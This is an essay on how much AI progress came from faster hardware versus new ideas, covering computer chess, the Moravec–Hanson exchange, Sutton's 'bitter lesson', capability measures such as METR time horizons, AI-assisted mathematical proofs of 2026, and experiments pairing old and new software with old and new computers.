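Chess programs avoided the long stall. Computer companies wanted the publicity, so they lent programmers their most powerful machines and built special ones. By Moravec's figures, the best programs' ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to more than 2,700, the level of a world champion, in 1997. He credits "a handful of good ideas", better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and above all a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

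A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then scores the final positions with an evaluation function, a formula based on factors such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king. It chooses the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays as well as possible. Alex Bernstein's program of the late 1950s, the first to play a complete game, played very badly. Ten years later MacHack, the first program to enter a tournament, drew one game and lost four. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. In the early 1980s Belle, with circuits designed only for chess, reached the standard of a national master. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in tournament play in 1988, and its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

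Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power they used. A tenfold increase in power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, and differences in power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Moravec's ten-millionfold increase is seven factors of ten, so at that rate it would be worth about 1,700 of the 1,900 points that programs gained by 1997. At the 200 points per factor of ten that the Deep Blue team had expected, it would be worth 1,400. Both figures probably overstate the effect of hardware, because programs also became faster and better designed over the same years, and this kind of comparison attributes those improvements to hardware.

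An idea can also help more on a faster machine. The best example in chess is alpha-beta pruning, which dates from the early decades of computer chess. If the program finds that a move would lose its queen to one reply, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that in the best case this lets a program look about twice as far ahead. Deep Blue examined nearly 40 billion positions for each move. Without pruning, it might have had to examine up to 40 billion times as many to find the same move. For a program that examines only 10,000 positions, pruning reduces the number of positions by a factor of 10,000 at most. Pruning is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, and it makes little sense to credit all of Deep Blue's strength to either the pruning or the chips.

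Deep Blue's designers did not think speed was enough. Their machine lost 4–2 to Kasparov in 1996, after he found gaps in its knowledge of chess. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report that they more than doubled the number of chess chips for the rematch, to 480, but spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. It grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000, many of them added in response to mistakes in earlier games. The search speed rose from 50–100 million positions a second to an average of 126 million. At 242 points for each factor of ten, that increase is worth between 25 and 100 points. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5, but a dozen games are too few to show how much of the change came from knowledge.

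Moravec thought Deep Blue also supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. He estimated that its chess-playing power was equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the 100 million he had calculated for a person, and found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Hsu's figures put Deep Blue at about 8 million MIPS, or a twelfth of a brain. That fraction would have sounded plausible too, so the match is weak evidence for Moravec's estimate.

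McCarthy accepted that much of the progress in computer chess came from better hardware. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that strong programs relied mainly on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s, careful programming and faster machines, and he correctly predicted that a computer could beat the world champion within ten years. He was disappointed by how that win came about. In *AI as Sport*, McCarthy (1997) compared computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists bred fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He thought Deep Blue needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player only because nobody understood how people choose which moves to think about. He expected better ideas to produce champion-level play with far less computing, and later programs that played well on old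 computers proved him right.

McCarthy's other example was the board game Go, which has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. He thought Go programs would stay weak until they could divide the board into regions and analyse each one, as people do. AlphaGo won in 2016 with a neural network that had learned to judge positions. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power. Go did need a new idea, as McCarthy said, but the idea that worked also needed far more computing power.

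### Why not buy a few supercomputers?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether slow computers explained the long stall. If AI was advancing slowly because each researcher had only 1 MIPS, the field could have dismissed most of its researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest. Hanson asked whether Moravec would support that.

Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money. Even a few million dollars saved over decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer, and weapons laboratories and codebreakers had most of those that existed. A few AI laboratories did receive the Connection Machine, which contained thousands of small processors. Moravec tried to run his robot program on one in 1992, but its processors exchanged data so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk.

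Moravec also calculated that Hanson's plan to give all the equipment to 1% of the sites would make each of those sites 100 times more powerful. With computers doubling in speed every year, they would get the same increase by waiting about seven years. He guessed that the political reaction to the plan would cut AI's funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would still be worthwhile, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the people gives each of them ten times as much.

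Moravec then tried a simple model in which 1,000 researchers start with computers that run at 100 MIPS and double in speed every year. The computers reach 100 million MIPS, his figure for a human brain, in year 20. If the field dismisses half of the researchers and spends the money on hardware, the rest get there in year 19. If it keeps only ten, they get there in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the discoveries that 1,000 would have made, because many discoveries depend on luck and a smaller group has fewer chances to get lucky.

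That answer is a large concession, because if ten researchers with supercomputers would run out of ideas, computing power is not the only limit on progress. Hanson noted that the model still lacked its most important part, a formula for how the number of successful experiments depends on both machines and people. He also suspected Moravec of choosing convenient examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields obviously needed fast computers. They chose problems where they thought the program's knowledge was the limit, and Moravec had no comparable evidence about those problems.

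### The bitter lesson

Twenty years later Rich Sutton, a leading researcher on programs that learn by trial and error, revived the argument in a different form. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern that recurs in several fields over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then computing becomes cheaper, and a more general method that can use the extra computing does far better. In chess and Go, programs that searched on a huge scale beat those built around human strategy. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat those based on expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

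Sutton's position differs slightly from Moravec's. Faster computers would not have made a hand-written set of language rules succeed, so someone first had to find a method that improves with more computing power. Sutton names two kinds, search and learning. In his account, ideas matter a great deal, but the most valuable ones make use of more computing power.

In *A Better Lesson*, published a week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that Sutton was overlooking most of the human work. Networks that recognise pictures usually apply the same small detector at every position, so that they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. A person designed that arrangement, and Brooks estimated that learning it from scratch would take many orders of magnitude more computing. People also choose the rest of the network's structure and label its training pictures. Even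 with all this human work, one network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a speed limit sign, because nothing in its design helped it recognise a red sign as red in different kinds of light. Brooks concluded that a fair comparison of methods has to count the human ingenuity each one requires, as well as the computing and energy.

Brooks's account of the history is more accurate than Sutton's in at least one case. Deep Blue relied on thousands of chess features that its designers had chosen and tuned with help from grandmasters, as well as on the massive search that Sutton credits with defeating Kasparov. Sutton's view fits later events better. Very large companies have since kept multiplying their spending, and the general methods have kept improving, although Brooks thought that methods only such companies could afford were not a sustainable way to make progress.

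Sutton complains that most researchers have worked as if the computing power available to them would never grow. If it didn't grow, he says, building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to make a program better. By Moravec's figures, the computing power available to most AI researchers did not in fact grow between 1960 and 1990. Writing rules for an expert system in 1980 was a sensible choice for a 1-MIPS machine, and it could become one again if computing stopped getting cheaper.

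## What can AI do now that it could not do in the 1960s?

Some of AI's founders thought the field had stopped trying to build intelligent machines. "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s," Marvin Minsky told an audience at Boston University, according to Wired News' *AI Founder Blasts Modern Research* (2003). He accused researchers of giving up on a fully autonomous thinking machine, and said the worst fad was "stupid little robots", which graduate students spent years soldering and repairing instead of making smart. He also complained that no computer could look around a room and describe it.

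Minsky returned to the subject in 2011, at an MIT symposium a few weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident. He asked why nobody had robots to send in to fix the reactors. He said AI had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s and then gone wrong, because students preferred robots that danced or played football to robots that could think. Patrick Winston, who had run MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, was milder. He blamed the loss of funding after the Cold War and early attempts to sell AI products, but above all the division of the field into narrow specialties, each devoted to one technique.

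Both men were complaining about the direction of research. They knew that computers could take dictation and play chess, but didn't think such abilities were adding up to general intelligence. Minsky's complaint about the room is now out of date, since anyone can photograph a room and ask a chatbot what is in it.

### Deutsch's argument

In a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, the physicist David Deutsch wrote that the field of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had made "no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". AGI is the attempt to build a machine with the full range of human thought.

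Deutsch thinks AGI is possible. In the 1980s he argued from quantum physics that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, and a working brain is a physical process. But he thinks nobody knows what program to write. A programmer who wants to convert temperatures can say in advance which output is right for each input. To do the same for a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers detect, the programmer would already need the explanation. Deutsch concluded that someone must first work out how people create explanations, which he considers a problem for philosophy. He thought a single idea might be enough, but that it would have to be one of the best ever.

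He also denied that a machine could get explanations by extrapolating from experience. For most of his life, every calendar date he saw began with "19", yet he wasn't surprised when dates began with "20", because he understood how calendars work. This is a good argument against a program that has seen only a list of recent years, but a weaker one against a program that has learned how counting works from many other examples, since that program would also expect 2000 to follow 1999.

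Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied within weeks. He agreed that AGI was possible and that it differed from products built for one purpose, but he saw no need to wait for a philosophical breakthrough. He blamed the lack of AGI on weak computers, very small research budgets for AGI, and the difficulty of getting several methods to work together in one system.

If Goertzel's explanation was right, much more money and computing power should have brought machines closer to general intelligence, but if Deutsch's was right, the extra resources should have produced only better tools.

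### Two programs of the 1960s

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known version, imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and put the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It had no information about boyfriends and would have treated a made-up word the same way. Weizenbaum was disturbed to find that people confided in it anyway.

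STUDENT, which Daniel Bobrow wrote at MIT in 1964, solved algebra problems written in English. In one problem, the number of customers Tom gets is twice the square of 20% of the number of advertisements he runs, and he runs 45. STUDENT split the text into short statements and turned phrases such as "twice" and "the square of" into arithmetic. It treated the remaining phrases, such as "the number of customers Tom gets", as names of unknown quantities. Then it solved the equations to find that Tom gets 162 customers (20% of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162).

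The method failed when ordinary English didn't fit the patterns. Bobrow noted that STUDENT always read "times" as multiplication, so it would interpret "the number of times I went to the movies" as "the number of" multiplied by "I went to the movies". Today's chatbots can handle both kinds of conversation and many others that neither programmer planned for.

### The length of tasks

One popular measure of AI progress is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI system on the same tasks several times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from how long people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured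 in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works alone for two hours (it usually finishes much sooner), or that it can do half of everything people do in two hours.

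The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. The increase from one hour to 27 over those 20 months implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure. The match is only approximate, because METR had to write new and harder tasks once the models had outgrown the old ones. It considered any measurement above 16 hours on the earlier set unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out that most of the times for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

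Some doublings may also be easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with the time people took. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This suggests that the chart exaggerates some of the earlier progress, but it doesn't account for the growth from one hour to 27.

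### A combined score

Epoch AI has a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The difficulty is that AI systems take different tests, and some tests are harder than others. The standard solution, which examiners also use for people, is to estimate the ability of each system and the difficulty of each question together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index made from mathematics tests:

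chance of a right answer = σ(a × (ability − difficulty))

Here *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A system whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, a system whose ability is two units above the difficulty has an 88% chance. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and Epoch AI then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 165 doesn't mean that a system is 10% more intelligent than one that scores 150.

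The best score on the main index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models not trained to do this have improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5's score about 13 months earlier, so the faster trend was still holding.

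The improvement may be less general than it looks from a single number. In April 2026 Epoch AI checked four measures of ability and found that progress had sped up on three, including the index and METR's time horizon. Reasoning models were improving two to three times as fast as the others. But these three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

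METR's series starts with models from 2019 and Epoch AI's analysis with one from 2022, so neither measure covers the earlier decades. They do rule out a stall in the last few years, at least on the kinds of tasks they include.

### Famous problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems in mathematics allow comparisons over a longer period because they don't change. The Riemann hypothesis was the same problem in 1966 as in 2026, and no program of the 1960s could have begun to work on it.

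A language model first settled a fairly well-known mathematical problem in May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The mathematician Paul Erdős had asked how to place points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. He believed that the best known arrangement could hardly be improved, but an OpenAI model found a better one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* raised a fair objection to treating this as a leap in ability. A skilled mathematician got an older, public version of ChatGPT to reproduce the result, so OpenAI may have searched through many problems until it found one that suited its model.

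The results that followed were much harder to attribute to a lucky search. In September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On October 6 it released hundreds more results. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts from a single model. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and each solution took three hours' worth of computing on average. The model left most of the problems unsolved, but it solved 90 from a list of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics.

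One of them was the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science since 2002. It is about colouring the points of a network. Each link has a rule that, once you colour the point at one end, allows only one colour at the other. If a colouring satisfies every rule, you can find it easily by colouring one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if you reach a contradiction. The conjecture concerns networks where no such colouring exists. It says that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a network where you can satisfy 99% of the rules from one where you can't satisfy even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as thousands of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

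The proof sets limits on many practical calculations. One example is dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. Because the conjecture is true, guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found a completely new construction in the AI's proof.

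A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function. Its zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are at the negative even numbers, and Riemann proposed that all the others lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved this with the company's model Claude. Their proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two groups of specialists confirmed it the next day.

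Few people had expected this so soon. Professional forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year. The seven problems include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis.

Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The proof is therefore evidence of what a leading mathematician and an AI can do together, and OpenAI's October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone.

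### Real work

A proof is either correct or not, and a computer can also check the answers to METR's main tasks. Much of the current scepticism is about tasks that don't have such clear answers.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts that AI has improved. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he calls Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code "a real advance", but he objects to what people infer from METR's chart. He argues that a system that fails half the time isn't reliable, and that success at software tasks is weak evidence of general intelligence, such as the ability to watch a new film and discuss its plot. He also thinks that much of the recent gain came from giving models conventional tools for running and checking code. If so, AI can still do more than before, but the gain is weaker evidence that the language models themselves have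 improved. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too tidy, because they rarely penalise mistakes, involve other people or require a worker to be careful with a limited resource.

AI companies have begun to publish figures that help to test these objections. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete tasks from its own research without help:

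| Human time needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks, whereas in March they had succeeded at 23% of tasks half as long. The length of task they could manage at that modest success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Their abilities were very uneven, though. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

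AI agents can complete much shorter tasks than METR's chart suggests. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from test scores were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors who have never seen the project before, and a specialist who knows it well might be as much as ten times faster. That could account for most of the difference at a 50% success rate, where OpenAI's agents manage about three hours and METR's horizon is 27 hours. It can't account for a factor of 33 or 41 at an 80% success rate, so Marcus seems right that reliability is the larger weakness.

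Judgement is another weakness. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and none of the designs was good enough. The best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

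The sceptics have good evidence that test scores overstate how useful AI is at work, but much less evidence that AI has stopped improving, because several measures of its performance on real work are rising too.

### Do these abilities amount to intelligence?

AI researchers have long complained that people stop calling a task "AI" once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet, and by that definition AI can never make progress. Lighthill thought in 1973 that machine recognition of handwriting was out of reach, but few people now think of a cheque-reading machine as intelligent.

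The opposite mistake is to equate doing well on a test with being intelligent. ELIZA's users made a similar mistake when they took fluent replies for understanding. A person who can prove hard theorems can usually plan a wedding too, so a mathematics exam is some evidence of a person's wider abilities. Understanding AI observes that a machine might prove the theorems but struggle to plan the wedding.

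Naming a test in advance deals with the first complaint, since nobody can then change the standard afterwards. The Riemann hypothesis was such a test. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the one mathematical result that people had singled out beforehand as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Naming the test in advance doesn't deal with the second complaint, because the skill behind the proof could still carry over to little else.

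Deutsch avoids both problems by denying that such abilities are relevant. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, by Deutsch and Siskin, lists "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI" among the points for a talk. He can accept every result of 2026 and still hold that there has been no progress towards AGI.

Mathematical proofs are a problem for Deutsch's 2012 argument that programmers couldn't specify an acceptable new explanation without already having it. A program such as Lean can recognise a correct proof that nobody has seen, so people could specify an acceptable proof of the Riemann hypothesis without already having one. The argument still applies to scientific explanations, because no program can check whether a new account of dark matter, for example, is a good one.

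He could also reply that a proof isn't an explanation. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as correct but learned little from its 166 dense pages. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues then found that the computer-checked version didn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the checked version does solve the problem, which would mean readers had been studying the wrong argument. The following month, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told reporters that no human yet fully understands the Riemann proof either. But people may just need more time. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof greatly, and Moshkovitz had already identified a new idea in the proof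 of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once asked Deutsch what would change his mind, and imagined a future model, GPT-8, that worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory uniting gravity with quantum physics, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. In his view, thinking is mainly choosing what to care about, and a machine that turns prompts into output hasn't done that. The proofs of 2026 fall short of this standard, however original they are, because OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems and Alpöge picked the Riemann hypothesis.

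## Are modern methods new, or 1960s ideas on faster computers?

AI's abilities in 2026 are new, but some of the ideas behind them are older than the Dartmouth workshop. Critics disagree about how old the important ideas are. Minsky thought AI had gone wrong after the 1970s. In 2017, CSUN, a university in California, shared a less severe article that traced almost every recent advance to a single breakthrough three decades earlier.

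### Where the parts of a language model came from

A language model learns to predict the next word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, produced imitation English in 1948 by choosing each word according to how often it followed the one before. IBM's speech recogniser relied on similar counts. A modern model uses a neural network instead, and most of the later ideas are about how to build and train that network.

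In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns into two classes. It answered "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs was high enough, and adjusted the weights when it got an example wrong. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) notes that the weights were motorised dials. Most of a language model's arithmetic still consists of weighted sums.

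Rosenblatt's machine trained only one layer of connections. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a way to train deeper networks one layer at a time, keeping the nodes that predicted best and feeding their outputs to the next layer. Two years later Shun'ichi Amari in Japan proposed adjusting more than one layer together, in small steps that reduce the error. So multilayer learning is a 1960s idea, though few Western researchers knew of this work.

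The mathematics of backpropagation, the backward calculation in training, comes from control theory. Around 1960, the engineers Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used the same kind of calculation to plan flight paths, working back from the end of a flight to each earlier steering decision. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published a general version for computer programs in 1970. According to course notes from UOIT, a Canadian university, its use in neural networks began with Paul Werbos in 1982. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986 by showing that the middle layers of a network could learn useful features on their own.

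Convolutional networks, the kind Brooks described, reuse one small detector across the whole picture. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early one, the Neocognitron, in 1980, and it could recognise handwritten characters. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network entirely by backpropagation. Convolutional networks were the first deep networks to be used commercially, though most language models have no convolutional layers.

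A network that read text one word at a time tended to lose track of the early words, because the error signal faded as backpropagation carried it back through many steps. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds a memory cell and learns when to write to it and when to read it. A version from a few years later also learned when to clear the cell. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, argues that many of the ideas behind the later boom came out of his Munich laboratory within twelve months in 1990–91. Other researchers dispute how much credit he deserves, but even by his account these ideas came a generation after the perceptron.

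Attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues introduced for translation in 2014, lets a network use information directly from any earlier word. For each word, the network scores how relevant every other word is, turns the scores into percentages, and blends information from the words in those proportions. In "the dog stayed home because it was ill", "it" should draw heavily on "dog". The transformer of 2017 replaced word-by-word reading with attention, so it can process a whole passage of training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of sums in parallel. It also used shortcuts that carry information past each layer, a 2015 idea that made very deep networks much easier to train.

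The newest technique is reinforcement learning on reasoning. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Learning by trial and error is old. Arthur Samuel's draughts program improved by playing against itself in the 1950s, and a standard formula for training networks this way dates from 1992. But reinforcement learning on reasoning works only if the model already solves some of the problems, since otherwise there is nothing to reward, and nobody used it to build a successful general reasoning model until 2024. The extra computing was modest at first. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, report that when the Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1, this stage took far less computing than the original training on text.

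### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the popular version of this history, a single book delayed the whole sequence. According to *Dude, Where's My Neural Net?*, an informal history by the software company Lexalytics, Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* exposed the limits of Rosenblatt's machine in 1969 and ended interest in neural networks.

The smallest example of those limits is "exclusive or", or XOR. The network sees two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron answers "yes" when

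w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ are the strengths, and b is a constant that it also learns. To compute XOR, it must meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | b ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 |

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two "no" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no choice of strengths works. Running Rosenblatt's perceptron on the fastest computer of 2026 would not enable it to compute XOR.

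Minsky and Papert proved a more general result about perceptrons whose inputs come from fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image. Such a perceptron can decide whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. With two points, this task is XOR.

They did not prove that networks with more layers have the same limit. Two middle nodes are enough for XOR. The first switches on when at least one input is 1, and the second when both are. The output node subtracts the second from the first and outputs "yes" if the result is above ½. For the inputs 1 and 0 the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and for 1 and 1 it is 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers had known since the 1940s that networks of simple nodes could carry out any logical operation.

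It was harder to get a machine to find such connection strengths itself. A perceptron's nodes switch abruptly from 0 to 1, so a slight change to one strength usually leaves the output unchanged and gives no indication of which way to adjust it. Backpropagation needs nodes that respond gradually. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would not help, but they presented this as an intuition for others to confirm or reject. Work in the 1980s showed that it was wrong. It is also an exaggeration to say that their book ended research on neural networks, since Amari and Fukushima both continued theirs through the 1970s.

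### A 1989 network on a 2022 laptop

Running an old program on a new computer, or a new program on an old one, is a better test of an idea's worth than its date. If faster machines explain all the progress, the old program should do as well as the new one when both run on a modern computer.

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, which read handwritten postal-code digits. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of class exercises based on this experiment, explains that designers of earlier networks had set some of the parameters by hand. LeCun's network learned all 9,760 of its parameters from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a 1989 workstation and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop, about 3,000 times as fast.

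The speed did almost nothing for accuracy. The original network misread 102 of 2,007 test digits, and the copy misread 82. Even that difference probably came from details of the reconstruction, because the original images are lost and Karpathy had to substitute similar ones. Training the same design for longer didn't help much either. Karpathy then added later ideas one after another:

| Design | Digits misread, out of 2,007 |
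|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 82 |
| + a newer formula for measuring error | 87 |
| + AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each connection | 72 |
| + copies of the images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| + dropout and a simpler response for each node | 32 |

Dropout switches off randomly chosen nodes during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Hinton's group introduced it in 2012. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors. They also made training take almost four times as long, so the improved network would have needed nearly 12 days on the 1989 workstation. LeCun had enough computing power for that, but he lacked the ideas behind this part of the improvement.

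More examples helped too. Trained on 50,000 images instead of 7,291, the 1989 design made 54 errors, or 24 with the later ideas added. After that Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. A transformer of about the same size did worse than the old convolutional design, and he concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

### A contest between old and new solvers

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a more complete swap of old and new software and hardware. A SAT solver takes a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that meet every condition. The basic method dates from the early 1960s. The solver guesses a value, works out what follows from it, and undoes the guess if it reaches a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning, in which the solver works out which guesses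 caused a contradiction and records a new condition that rules out that combination.

One team in the contest had solvers from 1996 to 2003 and a computer from 2019. The other had solvers from 2016 to 2019 and a computer from 1999. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. Averaging the published results for the three solvers in each group gives:

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
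| 1999 computer | 53 solved | 94 solved |
| 2019 computer | 80 solved | 191 solved |

On the old computer, the newer software solved 41 more problems than the old software did. Moving the old software to the newer computer added 27. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The newer solvers were written for fast machines with plenty of memory, and they lost much of their advantage on the old computer. The oldest solver, Grasp, went from 73 problems to only 76 with hardware twenty years newer.

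Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result. The contest also leaves out some of the progress since the 1960s, because Grasp already used clause learning.

### Old chess engines on new computers

Computer chess has improved through better software as well as faster hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the blogger hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. Rebel drew 18 of the 1,911 games and lost the rest. This result counts against Moravec's view that most of the improvement came from hardware, which the history of the best programs' ratings had seemed to support.

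The result implies a rating of about 2,690 for Rebel on the new machine. Rebel had scored 2,415 on a 1990s PC, so a computer about 200 times as fast added about 274 points. The gap between Rebel on the old PC and Stockfish on a new one was 1,215 points. Faster hardware accounts for 23% of that gap and better programming for 77%.

The earlier estimate of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power would have predicted a gain of about 560 points for Rebel, twice the actual gain. This is partly because extra speed helps less the further ahead a program already looks. For the same reason, hardware's share of the improvement depends on the period. Between the Stockfish versions of 2013 and 2021, hippke credits hardware with 30–50% of the improvement.

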